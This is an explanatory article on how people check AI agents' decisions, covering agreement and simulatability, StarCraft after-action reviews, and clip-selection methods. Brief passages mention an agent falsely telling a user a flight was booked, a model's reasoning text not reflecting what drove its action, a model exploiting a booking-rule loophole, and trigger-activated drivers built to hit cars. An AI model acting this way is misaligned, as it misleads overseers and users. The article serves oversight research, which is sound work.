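# Comparing an AI Agent's Simulated Actions with Human Reasoning

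## What is compared when a person checks an agent's decisions

People can learn how an AI agent makes decisions by comparing its simulated actions with human reasoning. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as moves in a game, commands on a computer or steps to settle a customer's complaint. People can run the agent in a simulation, replay its earlier actions, or have it decide real cases without acting on its decisions. They then compare its choices and reasons with their own. Hospitals, developers of automated cars and AI laboratories all do some version of this, usually before they let a system act on its own.

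Reviewers compare an agent's decisions with their own because testing can't cover every situation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A reviewer has to judge from a limited number of decisions what the agent will do elsewhere. If the agent decides as she does, and for the same reasons, she has some grounds for expecting it to continue doing so. Whether matching decisions give her those grounds depends on exactly what she compared.

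### The agent, its policy and its record

The word "agent" covers a wide range of systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade them by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A chess program would rate low on generality and an all-purpose office assistant high, but both take a series of actions, and a person can ask whether any one of them was good.

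Take an online shop that uses a language model to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either pays or refuses. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. Nobody need have written that rule down; in a system that learned from data, the policy is whatever the training produced. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function π, so that π(s) is the action the agent takes in situation s. A language model may answer the same request differently on different runs, and for such a system π gives a probability for each action. (The shop has a refund policy in the everyday sense too. To keep the two apart, call that one the shop's terms.)

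A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. For a refund, it would include the customer's message, the order lookup and its result, any reasoning the model wrote, the payment and the closing email. Developers also call it a transcript or a trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may finish by telling the user that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

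The *decision logic* is the set of considerations that produce the action, such as the purchase date or the customer's tone, and it does not appear in the trajectory. Even a model's written reasoning is more of its output, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes such text as "at best a partial and unreliable record" of the process behind the answer.

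Reviewers can obtain decisions to check in several ways. *Replay* means showing a recorded trajectory again, or running the agent again from a recorded situation. For example, the shop's manager opens last Tuesday's refund and steps through it. *Resampling* means having the model generate a new response from a recorded starting point. The manager gives the agent Tuesday's message twenty times and counts the refunds. In a *shadow run*, the agent works on live cases, and staff record its decisions but do not carry them out. For a month, the agent decides every request while clerks who cannot see its decisions answer the customers. Hospitals call this a silent trial. A *preview* shows the agent's proposed action, or its expected effects, before anything happens. The manager sees "Refund $80 to this card?" on her screen, with buttons to approve or refuse.

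Only the preview lets the reviewer's verdict change the case at hand. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review step in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer its context, records her decision and resumes accordingly. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a supervisor that is itself an AI model. The test stops an agent before every irreversible action and shows the supervisor the task, the available tools, the trajectory so far and the pending action. The supervisor can step in once per run. It loses credit for letting a mistake through or for breaking a run that would have succeeded, so it has to predict what the agent will do next as well as judge the pending action.

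### Three comparisons

A manager checking an agent's decision can ask whether the agent did what she would have done, whether it did what she expected, or whether it gave the reason she would have given. People easily shift between these questions, but the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

A person who compares an agent's actions with her own measures *agreement*, the share of cases in which the two choose the same action, whether or not that action is right. This measure is probably so common because it needs only two lists of decisions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that tests of language models' moral competence mostly check whether the models match human judgments, and that such tests may miss the reasoning that real use requires.

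A manager can test her understanding of an agent by predicting its action and comparing her prediction with what it does. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts what the agent will do in a given situation. For example, the manager reads a message about a kettle bought 12 days ago and writes down "refund" before the agent answers. In *counterfactual simulation*, she predicts what the agent would do if a stated detail of the situation were different. She knows the agent refunded the kettle, and predicts what it would have done if the customer had bought it 45 days ago. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this task to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor answer once without an explanation and once with it, to isolate what the explanation contributes.

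A person can predict an agent's decisions perfectly and still disagree with them. For example, a manager who has noticed that the agent gives in to angry customers will expect it to pay one she would refuse. A person can also predict well without knowing how the agent works, by asking what she would do herself, as long as the agent usually does the same. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against this by balancing their test items between those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, so that people could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

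*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a system, usually with the help of an explanation. The term originally had a stricter meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggested that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tasks in which people only predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer, or say what must change in the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal replaced the second task with predicting the output for an edited input, which is easier to run at scale. The newer tests suit models far too large to work through by hand, but they are weaker evidence of understanding because a person can predict the output correctly without following the model's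 calculations.

That leaves the agent's stated reason and the reviewer's. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. When the refund agent writes "purchased within 30 days" under a payment, it gives a reason that favours paying, but the date may not have influenced the payment. If the manager would have written the same words, that shows only that the two texts match. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) calls this difficulty the "facsimile problem": nothing in the design of language models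 guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the moral reasoning the answer displays. The reviewer's stated reason has a similar weakness, because, as Lipton pointed out, people's explanations of their actions are unlikely to reveal how their brains arrived at them.

### Ten refunds, and an eleventh

Suppose a shop's terms allow refunds within 30 days of purchase, and the manager applies them as written. The agent has instead learned to grant refunds when the customer's message is angry and refuse them when it is calm. Unaware of this, the manager takes ten requests from the files and compares the agent's decisions with their own.

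| Case | Days since purchase | Wording | Manager | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | angry | refund | refund |
| 2 | 8 | angry | refund | refund |
| 3 | 12 | angry | refund | refund |
| 4 | 17 | angry | refund | refund |
| 5 | 21 | angry | refund | refund |
| 6 | 29 | angry | refund | refund |
| 7 | 34 | calm | refuse | refuse |
| 8 | 41 | calm | refuse | refuse |
| 9 | 58 | calm | refuse | refuse |
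| 10 | 90 | calm | refuse | refuse |

The person and the agent agree on all ten decisions. The pattern in the files is also plausible, since a customer whose new kettle has just failed is cross, while one who writes after two months knows she is late and asks politely.

Two yes-or-no details allow four kinds of request: recent and angry, recent and calm, old and angry, and old and calm. The ten cases in the table cover only two of these kinds, with six that are recent and angry and four that are old and calm. The date rule and the anger rule give the same answer on all ten. Each rule predicts every decision with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1¹⁰/1¹⁰ = 1. If the manager started out thinking the date rule nine times as likely as the anger rule, she should still think so at the end, and a thousand more requests of the same two kinds would not change that. The test does help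 rule out an agent that tosses a coin, which would match her on all ten only once in 1,024 tries, but it does not help her decide between the date rule and the anger rule.

The eleventh case has to be of a kind missing from the table, and the cleanest way to make one is to take a case already on file and change one thing. Case 8 is a calm message sent 41 days after purchase. The manager rewrites it in angry words, leaves the date and everything else alone, and runs the agent again. She would still refuse, because 41 is more than 30. The agent pays. Only the wording changed, so the wording made the difference. (If the agent's answers vary from run to run, one switch could be luck, and she would resample both versions. Eighteen refunds in twenty runs of the angry message against one in twenty of the calm one would be hard to put down to chance.)

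Case 11 rules out the date rule but does not settle which rule the agent has. Any rule based on these two details assigns "refund" or "refuse" to each of the four kinds of request, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The first ten cases fix two of the four answers and leave four rules: pay if recent, pay if angry, pay only if both, and pay if either. Case 11 leaves two, pay if angry and pay if either. A recent, calm request would distinguish them, so the manager takes case 3 and softens the wording. The agent refuses, which means it would have denied a refund to a customer who was entitled to one. With a third detail that might matter, such as whether the item cost more than $100, there are eight kinds of request and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Twelve cases chosen well to test date and tone may not cover most of those kinds.

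Yamada (2010) states in *Rule Following* that every action conforms to infinitely many rules, because any condition that happens to be true at the time can serve as the "if" of a rule, but only some of those rules help guide the action. The best-known example is the philosopher Saul Kripke's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 has followed a pattern that fits both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke used the example to question whether any fact determines what a person means by "plus". The manager's problem is more modest, since she can test the agent on 68 + 57 if she thinks to try it.

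Most of the work therefore goes into deciding what to vary. The UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, describes a similar procedure for moral judgement, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed in the journal *Nature*. Testers would change details that ought to matter and details that ought not to, and see which ones affect the model's response. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually more acceptable when it hides a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

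### Agreement, correctness and shared logic

By the shop's terms both parties were right in all ten of the original cases, and they still had different logic. It takes only a small change to the story for them to agree and both be wrong. Say the shop had extended its window to 60 days for the holidays and the manager missed the notice. Then she and the agent both wrongly refused cases 7, 8 and 9. Agreement is still ten out of ten, with seven correct decisions each. In case 11, the angry message on day 41, the manager refuses and is wrong, while the agent pays and is right, though it would have paid on day 400 too. After eleven cases the agent has eight correct decisions and its reviewer has seven. (The calm customer in case 12 brings them level.)

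An agent can also use the same logic as a person and reach different decisions. If it applies the 30-day rule as the manager does but reads a wrong purchase date from the order database, it will refuse refunds she would approve. The fault is in the data, so retraining the agent to consider dates would be wasted effort.

When the manager and the agent disagree, she therefore has to check her own decision as well as the agent's. People who write tests for agents regularly face the same problem. Anthropic reports that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking rules and got the user a better result than the test allowed for. In another set of tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grading required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the target.

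The agent's logic does not have to match the person's in every respect. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same algorithm on the same basic architecture. Richardson and colleagues think the strong standard is too demanding for comparing brains with computers, and the shop does not need it. The shop needs refunds to depend on the purchase date and not on the customer's temper, and an agent could achieve that by means no clerk would recognise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against what some philosophers call anthropocentric bias, the habit of dismissing an ability because a system does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. A manager who always looks at the date first would be making that mistake if she marked the agent down for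 checking the payment record before the date.

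## After-action review of a StarCraft II agent

The shop's manager could see only the refund agent's decisions, so she had to infer its rule from them. But a program that plans by searching ahead computes the positions it might reach and assigns each a value. A reviewer who can see those values can check the program's calculations as well as its decisions. Researchers at Oregon State University designed a review procedure for one such agent, which plays a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They adapted the procedure from one the US Army uses with soldiers.

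### The Army's review and its adaptation

The U.S. Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s, mainly to give soldiers feedback after training exercises. The Army's 2013 guide, *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)*, divides the review into four parts. The participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, decide what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task differently next time. A facilitator guides the discussion, but the soldiers supply the answers. The guide warns leaders against turning the review into a critique, because soldiers remember more of what they find out for themselves. The review needs little equipment. In one of the guide's examples, a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post reconstructs the fight with pinecones for its members.

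Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, turned this into a seven-step procedure for one person reviewing an agent. They chose the Army's method partly because a meta-analysis of 61 studies had found that it moderately improved human performance. In their version, a facilitator first explains how the evaluation works and then what the agent is trying to achieve. The reviewer says what should happen next, watches and describes the agent's move, says why she thinks it happened, and says what she would change. She repeats those four steps for each decision under review, then sums up what she has learned about the agent.

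Soldiers can tell the group why they acted as they did, but the agent can't, so AAR/AI gives the reviewer a display of its calculations. The opening question also changes, because soldiers have orders to compare with events and the agent has only the aim of winning. The reviewer's own expectation therefore replaces the plan. The first study of the procedure, *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), asked participants what they thought "should happen" in the next three rounds. Participants could answer with the move they expected from the agent or the move they would have made themselves, which are different comparisons. The later experiment asked what the agent would do, which makes the step a forward simulation.

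### The game and the search tree

In the researchers' game, Tug of War, two AI players fight along two lanes. Each player has a base, called a nexus, at its end of each lane. Every round, a player receives 100 minerals, the game's currency, and can spend its savings on buildings that produce troops in one lane. A building for marines costs 50 minerals, one for banelings (which explode on contact) 75, and one for immortals (slow and heavily shielded) 200. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. A player can also buy up to three pylons, each adding 75 minerals a round to its income. The troops march and fight without further instructions. Destroying either enemy nexus wins the game. If all four nexuses are still standing after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest one loses.

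The agent chooses its purchases with three learned functions. One ranks the possible purchases, another predicts the next round's state from both players' purchases, and the third estimates who will win from a given state. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of the search. The agent considers its own 20 most promising purchases and the opponent's 10 most promising ones, which makes 20 × 10 = 200 predicted states for the next round. From each of those, it considers 5 purchases of its own and 3 by the opponent, which makes 200 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 predicted states two rounds ahead. It estimates the chance of winning from each of these and works backwards by the minimax rule, choosing the purchase that gives the best result if the opponent always does whatever is worst for the agent.

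Reviewers see this search as a tree that explains the agent's move. Because the tree is the calculation that selected the move, an error in it is an error in the agent's decision logic. A language model's stated reason, by contrast, may have played no part in its action. The tree shows the learned functions' predictions but not how they arrived at them. One of Mai and colleagues' participants complained about this, asking why the agent "came up with these numbers".

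### Failures and faults

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether the procedure helps people find such errors. They borrowed two terms from software engineering. A *failure* is an action that someone who knows the game would judge not good enough, and a *fault* is the reasoning error that caused it. When the refund agent turned away a calm customer 12 days after purchase, the refusal was a failure, and the agent's reliance on tone was the fault. The same fault was present in the ten cases the agent decided correctly. A reviewer who looks only for bad actions will miss a fault until it causes a failure.

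The experiment used ten faults, five at each of two decision points in a single game. One was a pair of flipped win probabilities at decision point 8. In part of the tree there, the agent was comparing several purchases that it might make a round later, and two of them were almost the same:

| Row of the tree | Agent's purchase | Chance of winning | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | one marine building | over 99% | agent destroys the enemy's top nexus |
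| 1C | two marine buildings | 0.1% | enemy destroys the agent's bottom nexus |

One more marine building cannot turn a near-certain win into a near-certain defeat. The function estimating the winner most likely assigned the result in row 1C to the wrong player. A participant who knew what marines do could spot this by comparing neighbouring rows, without knowing anything about neural networks.

Under the minimax rule, this fault should not have changed the agent's move. At that point in the tree the agent takes the best of its own options, so it would ignore a false 0.1% when the next row has a 99% option. An error in the opposite direction is more dangerous, because the agent may head for a lost position that is scored at 99%. One of the ten faults was of this kind. The display predicted victory even though the agent's own nexus had no health left.

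### The experiment

Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They assigned 33 of them by coin toss to AAR/AI (the review group) and 32 to a comparison group. The sessions lasted about two hours over video call, including a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers told all participants that the agent would lose and asked them to find problems in its actions.

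Both groups watched the same replay and saw the same search trees. At each decision point the replay paused, and participants predicted which lane the agent would build in and what it would buy. After watching the move, both groups wrote down what the agent had done, and the review group also wrote why they thought it had done so and what they would change. Next, everyone opened the tree, clicked on anything that looked wrong and described the problem. For each problem, the review group again wrote what had happened, why they thought it had happened and what they would change, and they could also add their own label. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the comparison group could explore it in any order.

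Participants earned one point for marking a fault's location and up to one more for describing it, so a perfect score was 20. Recall is a participant's points divided by 20. Precision is those points divided by the most the participant could have earned with the number of reports they submitted.

| Average per person | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
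| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The review group scored about 4.7 points out of 20, and the comparison group about 1.6. The review group did better on all ten faults. Its odds of finding any particular fault were 5.889 times as high, which Khanna and colleagues describe as being almost six times as likely to find it. But a ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of likelihoods. If 5% of the comparison group found a fault, the odds would be 1 to 19. Odds six times higher, 6 to 19, would mean that 24% of the review group found it, which is not quite five times the comparison group's percentage. The difference between the two ratios is larger for faults that more people find.

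The review group's higher precision suggests that it didn't produce twice as many reports just by flagging indiscriminately, although the difference in precision was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Both groups' precision figures understate how often their reports were correct, because a second report of the same fault earned no further credit but still counted as a report.

### What made the difference

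Both groups made predictions, and no group went straight to the replay, so the experiment can't show whether predicting helped people find faults. It may have helped, since committing to a guess makes a person notice when the agent does something else. The results cover the faults people found, not how often their predictions came true.

Scoring the predictions would have been difficult too. If someone expects the agent to buy two marine buildings in the top lane and it buys three there, an all-or-nothing score marks her guess as just as wrong as a guess of immortals in the bottom lane. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues later examined how to measure such predictions in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2025).

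Only the review group had the extra questions, the labels and the rule about finishing a row. Its members also spent significantly longer at both decision points, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time. People whose labels for problems used ideas about AI ("bad prediction"), arithmetic ("number off") or concepts from the game tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. Labelling may have helped them see patterns, or people who understood more may just have written better labels. Separating the effects of the questions, the labels and the rule would require repeating the experiment with one of them removed at a time.

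Still, the main comparison is fair because participants were randomly assigned to use the procedure or not, and both groups had the same information. People did poorly when given an explanation without further guidance, and a fixed series of questions improved their results considerably.

### Easy faults and hard ones

The researchers had chosen errors that were objectively wrong, mostly because they broke the rules of the game. In one, a damaged nexus recovered its health, which cannot happen. In another, the enemy had two immortals when its only building for them could have produced one. A player who knows the rules can catch these errors inside the tree without judging the agent's strategy. The refund agent's error was harder to recognise because paying angry customers is not impossible. A reviewer would catch it only if the display showed that tone had influenced the decision and she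 knew that it shouldn't.

The faults were also larger than life. All ten began as errors the agent made on its own, but people in trial runs rarely noticed the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated them. The published list gives an exaggeration for nine of the ten, including the flipped probabilities. In those places participants were looking at partly altered figures, not at the agent's exact reasoning. The one fault left alone is number 6, a single missing marine in a lane where neither player's choices had differed. Number 6 is also the fault that nobody in the comparison group found. (The paper's numbering is not consistent throughout, so the match may be accidental.)

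Participants also had help that a real reviewer would not get. They knew that the agent was going to lose, and the researchers had picked both decision points because they contained faults. A real reviewer would have to choose which moments to review, which is itself difficult. No participant examined a stretch of sound play, so the study did not measure how many problems people would report in an agent that had none. A manager reviewing an agent with a good record would start with less suspicion and have many more decisions to look through.

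Even so, the review group missed more than three quarters of the available points. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour limit contributed, which is plausible. But for now, the procedure is much better at finding some of an agent's faults than at showing that none are left.

Reviewers can also see reasoning that isn't there. In Mai and colleagues' study, 11 students used AAR/AI to review every third decision of a game. Most liked the structure, and several said it kept their thinking organised or logical. But some became certain that the agent was following a long-term plan. One participant attributed its build-up of troops to "a whole game plan from the beginning", although the agent looked only two rounds ahead. People who think in terms of strategy will see one in a series of moves, and the review's questions may not expose the mistake. Showing reviewers the agent's full search tree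 may partly help. Dodge and colleagues' second study compared the full tree with a version pruned to the values of the agent's options. Participants with the full tree could check the agent's predictions against what happened next and show that some were false.

Expertise and time also help. Lam and colleagues had five of the system's own developers and designers spend about four hours searching for faults in 13 games the agent had lost. The team focused on the moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. In one case, the agent had wrongly predicted that a nexus, a type of base, would regain health. Once the team had noticed this error, they could state it as a general rule, so they wrote a script to search for it elsewhere. In four of the six lost games they searched, the agent had made the same error at the decision point just before its defeat. The team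 suspected that the agent had seen too few badly damaged bases in training because it usually won. Testing this explanation would require changing the training and running the agent again.

The developers thought the agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game. They could still find fault with its play, because it takes far less skill to know that a player whose base is destroyed cannot win than to choose a better move.

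### Debriefing an AI teammate

AAR/AI treats the agent as something to inspect. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, returned to the military model, in which teammates review a mission together. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* describes the tool they built around the block-building game Minecraft. A person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards the person can replay the mission as two synchronised videos, one from each player's viewpoint, with the agent's decisions marked on the timeline. The person can also use a chat window beside the videos to ask the language model GPT-4 what the agent did and why.

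If the person sees the agent chopping wood long after there is enough for the whole house, she can ask which phase of its program it was in at that moment. GPT-4 receives the current playback time, a description of the mission and the agents, and a log of events, but not the video.

The quality of its answers therefore depends on what the log contains. One of the two agents supplied with the tool follows a decision tree, a fixed set of branching rules, and the log records which branch was active at each event. An answer about the wood can be based on the rule that produced the chopping, which the user could look up herself. The other agent is a language model, and its log contains its conversation with the player and the commands it issued. GPT-4 has to guess the agent's reasons from that conversation and those commands, much as a human reviewer would. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work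 in which language models explained robots' log files clearly but not always accurately.

They reported no results from users. They proposed an experiment in which people would build three houses, with or without a debrief after each, while the researchers introduced random errors into the agent's perception, decisions or actions to see whether people could tell what had gone wrong. This would compare people who had the tool with people who had no review at all, which the StarCraft study did not do.

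The idea has since moved from Minecraft to military aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a successor for the US Air Force, which plans to fly uncrewed jets alongside human pilots. The pilots would question the system about an uncrewed jet's decisions as they would question another pilot in a debriefing. Andrew Heier, who leads the programme, acknowledges that the system could invent answers, as other language models can. The laboratory has given an Air Force unit a prototype to try, but has not reported whether pilots who use it find more of the aircraft's faults.

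## Choosing which moments of an agent's behaviour to show

The researchers in the StarCraft study picked their two decision points because they knew both contained faults. Someone reviewing an agent before release does not know where its faults are and cannot watch everything it does. A self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam and two seconds avoiding a cyclist, and a reviewer who sees only the jam does not find out how the car responds to cyclists. Her verdict therefore depends heavily on how a person or program chose the clips.

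### Finding the moments with most at stake

Amir and Amir (2018) described HIGHLIGHTS, a program that chooses the clips automatically. They compared its summaries to the videos that sports scouts make of a player's best moments, but said the summaries should also include failures. HIGHLIGHTS works on agents that learned by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). Many such agents assign each possible action a number, called a Q-value, that estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and then carries on as usual.

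HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of a state s, meaning the situation the agent is in, by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over all the actions a available in that state. For a car approaching its motorway exit the gap is large, because missing the exit means a long detour. Here are two invented states from Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase:

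| State | Left | Right | Up | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty junction | 300 | 296 | 290 | 10 |
| Ghost close by on the left | 40 | 310 | 308 | 270 |

With room for only one clip, HIGHLIGHTS would show the ghost.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran each agent through 50 simulated games, calculated the gap at every step and kept a list of five states. Once the list was full, a new state replaced the one with the smallest gap, but only if its own gap was larger. The program saved a clip of 40 consecutive states around each listed state, including ten after it, so that viewers could see how the agent got into the situation and what happened next. After adding a state, it waited 50 states before considering another, to keep the clips from overlapping.

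The five states with the largest gaps may all show nearly the same scene. When *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the formula to Pac-Man, the important states had Pac-Man right next to food or fairly close to a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, and replaces that one if the new gap is larger. This lets a less important but different scene stay on the list.

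Amir and Amir noted that the worst action is a poor baseline for the formula when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider it. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) instead used the gap between the best action and the second best. The junction then scores 4 and the ghost 2, which reverses their order in the table. The ghost scores lower because, with a ghost on the left, one move is terrible but the other two are about equally good. The later formula therefore selects states where only one move is good, rather than states where a mistake would do serious damage.

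### Do the clips help?

Amir and Amir recruited 40 people online and showed them clips of three Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants compared two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents whenever they picked the better one. They saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, and clips from the start of play.

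The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening moments. They were 2.4 times as high as with random clips, but that advantage was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage over random clips was clearer. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents. Participants often mentioned that its clips showed a ghost catching the weakest agent.

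The opening moments misled viewers about the easiest pair of agents, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and viewers mistook this for bad play. People were also poor judges of how much they had learned. On one pair, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think it is enough because they do not know what it omits.

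HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline in its user study. But participants in the Pac-Man study only had to say which agent was better, and the method has a weakness when the task is to find out what is wrong with an agent.

### Faults that the agent's own values hide

HIGHLIGHTS calculates the gap from the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent has never learned to avoid ghosts that come out of a side tunnel. It meets one on the left and values the three moves at 312, 310 and 308. It goes left and the ghost catches it. Because the Q-values don't reflect the danger, the gap is only 4, less than at the empty junction, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves this moment out of the summary.

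HIGHLIGHTS can still expose an agent that makes the wrong choice where its values differ widely. If the agent had the values for left and right the wrong way round, at 310 and 40, the gap would be 270 and viewers would see it run into the ghost. The method will tend to miss an agent whose values barely differ when they should.

Amir and Amir acknowledged that weak agents may not recognise the states people care about and suggested combining the values of several agents. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the selected clips as "representative of the agent's best performance" and proposes further criteria for choosing them.

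A program that selects from recorded games also cannot show a state the agent never reached. If the agent always turns back before a bridge, no clip will show what it does on the bridge. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers methods that create the states instead. One runs the agent from chosen states to show how it may behave if it meets different situations in testing than in training. Another generates states in which the agent gives a particular action a high value, so a person can check whether the action makes sense there. This second method might catch the tunnel fault, because some of the states in which the agent gives going left a high value would have a ghost on the left.

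Clips of dramatic moments are also weak evidence of how often such moments occur. Developers can sample from real use instead, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations before a model's release, but a small sample will contain few rare events.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir found HIGHLIGHTS unsuited to comparing two competent agents. Both agents may have their largest gaps between action values in the same states and make the same good move there, so their clips look alike even if they play differently elsewhere. If the clips show different situations, the viewer cannot tell what either agent would have done in the other's situation.

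The DISAGREEMENTS program runs two agents through the same game. The first agent chooses the actions, and at every state the program checks which action the second would take. Where the actions differ, the program lets the second agent play for a few steps, records the result, then rewinds and continues with the first. Afterwards the agents swap roles.

Many disagreements are trivial. For example, two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks each disagreement by the difference in value between the two end positions. It puts both agents' values on a common scale, adds them together for each position, and takes the difference between the totals. A disagreement ranks high when both agents rate one end position as good and the other as bad.

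Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw the disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled, and several of them called the best agent indecisive, probably because one clip showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. Each agent had only five clips, so a single odd one could determine how people judged it.

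The second experiment was less convincing. Forty-five people watched clips of driving agents and said which agent showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. They did significantly better with disagreement clips in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane.

A human reviewer could in principle replace the second agent, and the program would then find the moments where she and the first agent choose different moves. But she would have to give her move in thousands of states. Using another trained agent avoids that work but misses any fault the two agents share. For example, if neither has learned about the side tunnel, both go left and the program finds no disagreement to show.

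### Letting the reviewer ask

A reviewer who suspects a particular behaviour can search for it directly. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) describes a tool that finds clips matching a description. Using drop-down menus, the reviewer might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and stays behind some car throughout. The tool translates this request into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and searches a library of recorded drives. If it finds nothing, the reviewer learns that the recordings contain no such case, which a HIGHLIGHTS summary would not show.

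In a first study, 40 people without AI training matched descriptions, queries and clips. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. The second study tested whether the tool helps people find faults. The researchers made faulty drivers by combining two agents. An ordinary driver controlled the car until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane next to another car, and then a second agent took over. In one version the second agent preferred the top lane, and in the other it tried to hit other cars.

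Thirteen people who had taken at least one AI course looked for the triggers, eight with ASQ-IT and five with 40 clips ranked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They first had to pick the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users worked through the options and found it, six of them as soon as they queried the right one. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and based their answers mostly on how often they had seen each trigger.

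For the second driver, participants first watched two videos of the fault and guessed the trigger, then used their tool to check the guess. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their answer. Four of the new answers were better and two scored the same. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user changed hers, and her new answer was worse.

Thirteen people are too few to show how large the advantage is, or to rule out that the ASQ-IT group was better at the task. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that the HIGHLIGHTS users made better first guesses, and that ASQ-IT's advantage appeared only once people began checking. That fits the tool's purpose, which is to help a person test an idea she already has. The menus also have to be able to express her idea, and an expert decides in advance what they offer. People in the first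 study wanted options for the car's speed and its distance from other cars, which the menus lacked, so they would have found it hard to ask about a fault that depended on speed.

### Copying the choices or inferring a goal

Even well-chosen clips show only a tiny part of what an agent might do, so viewers have to extrapolate to the rest. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied two ways of extrapolating. Viewers can expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen, or they can infer the agent's goal and work out which actions would achieve it.

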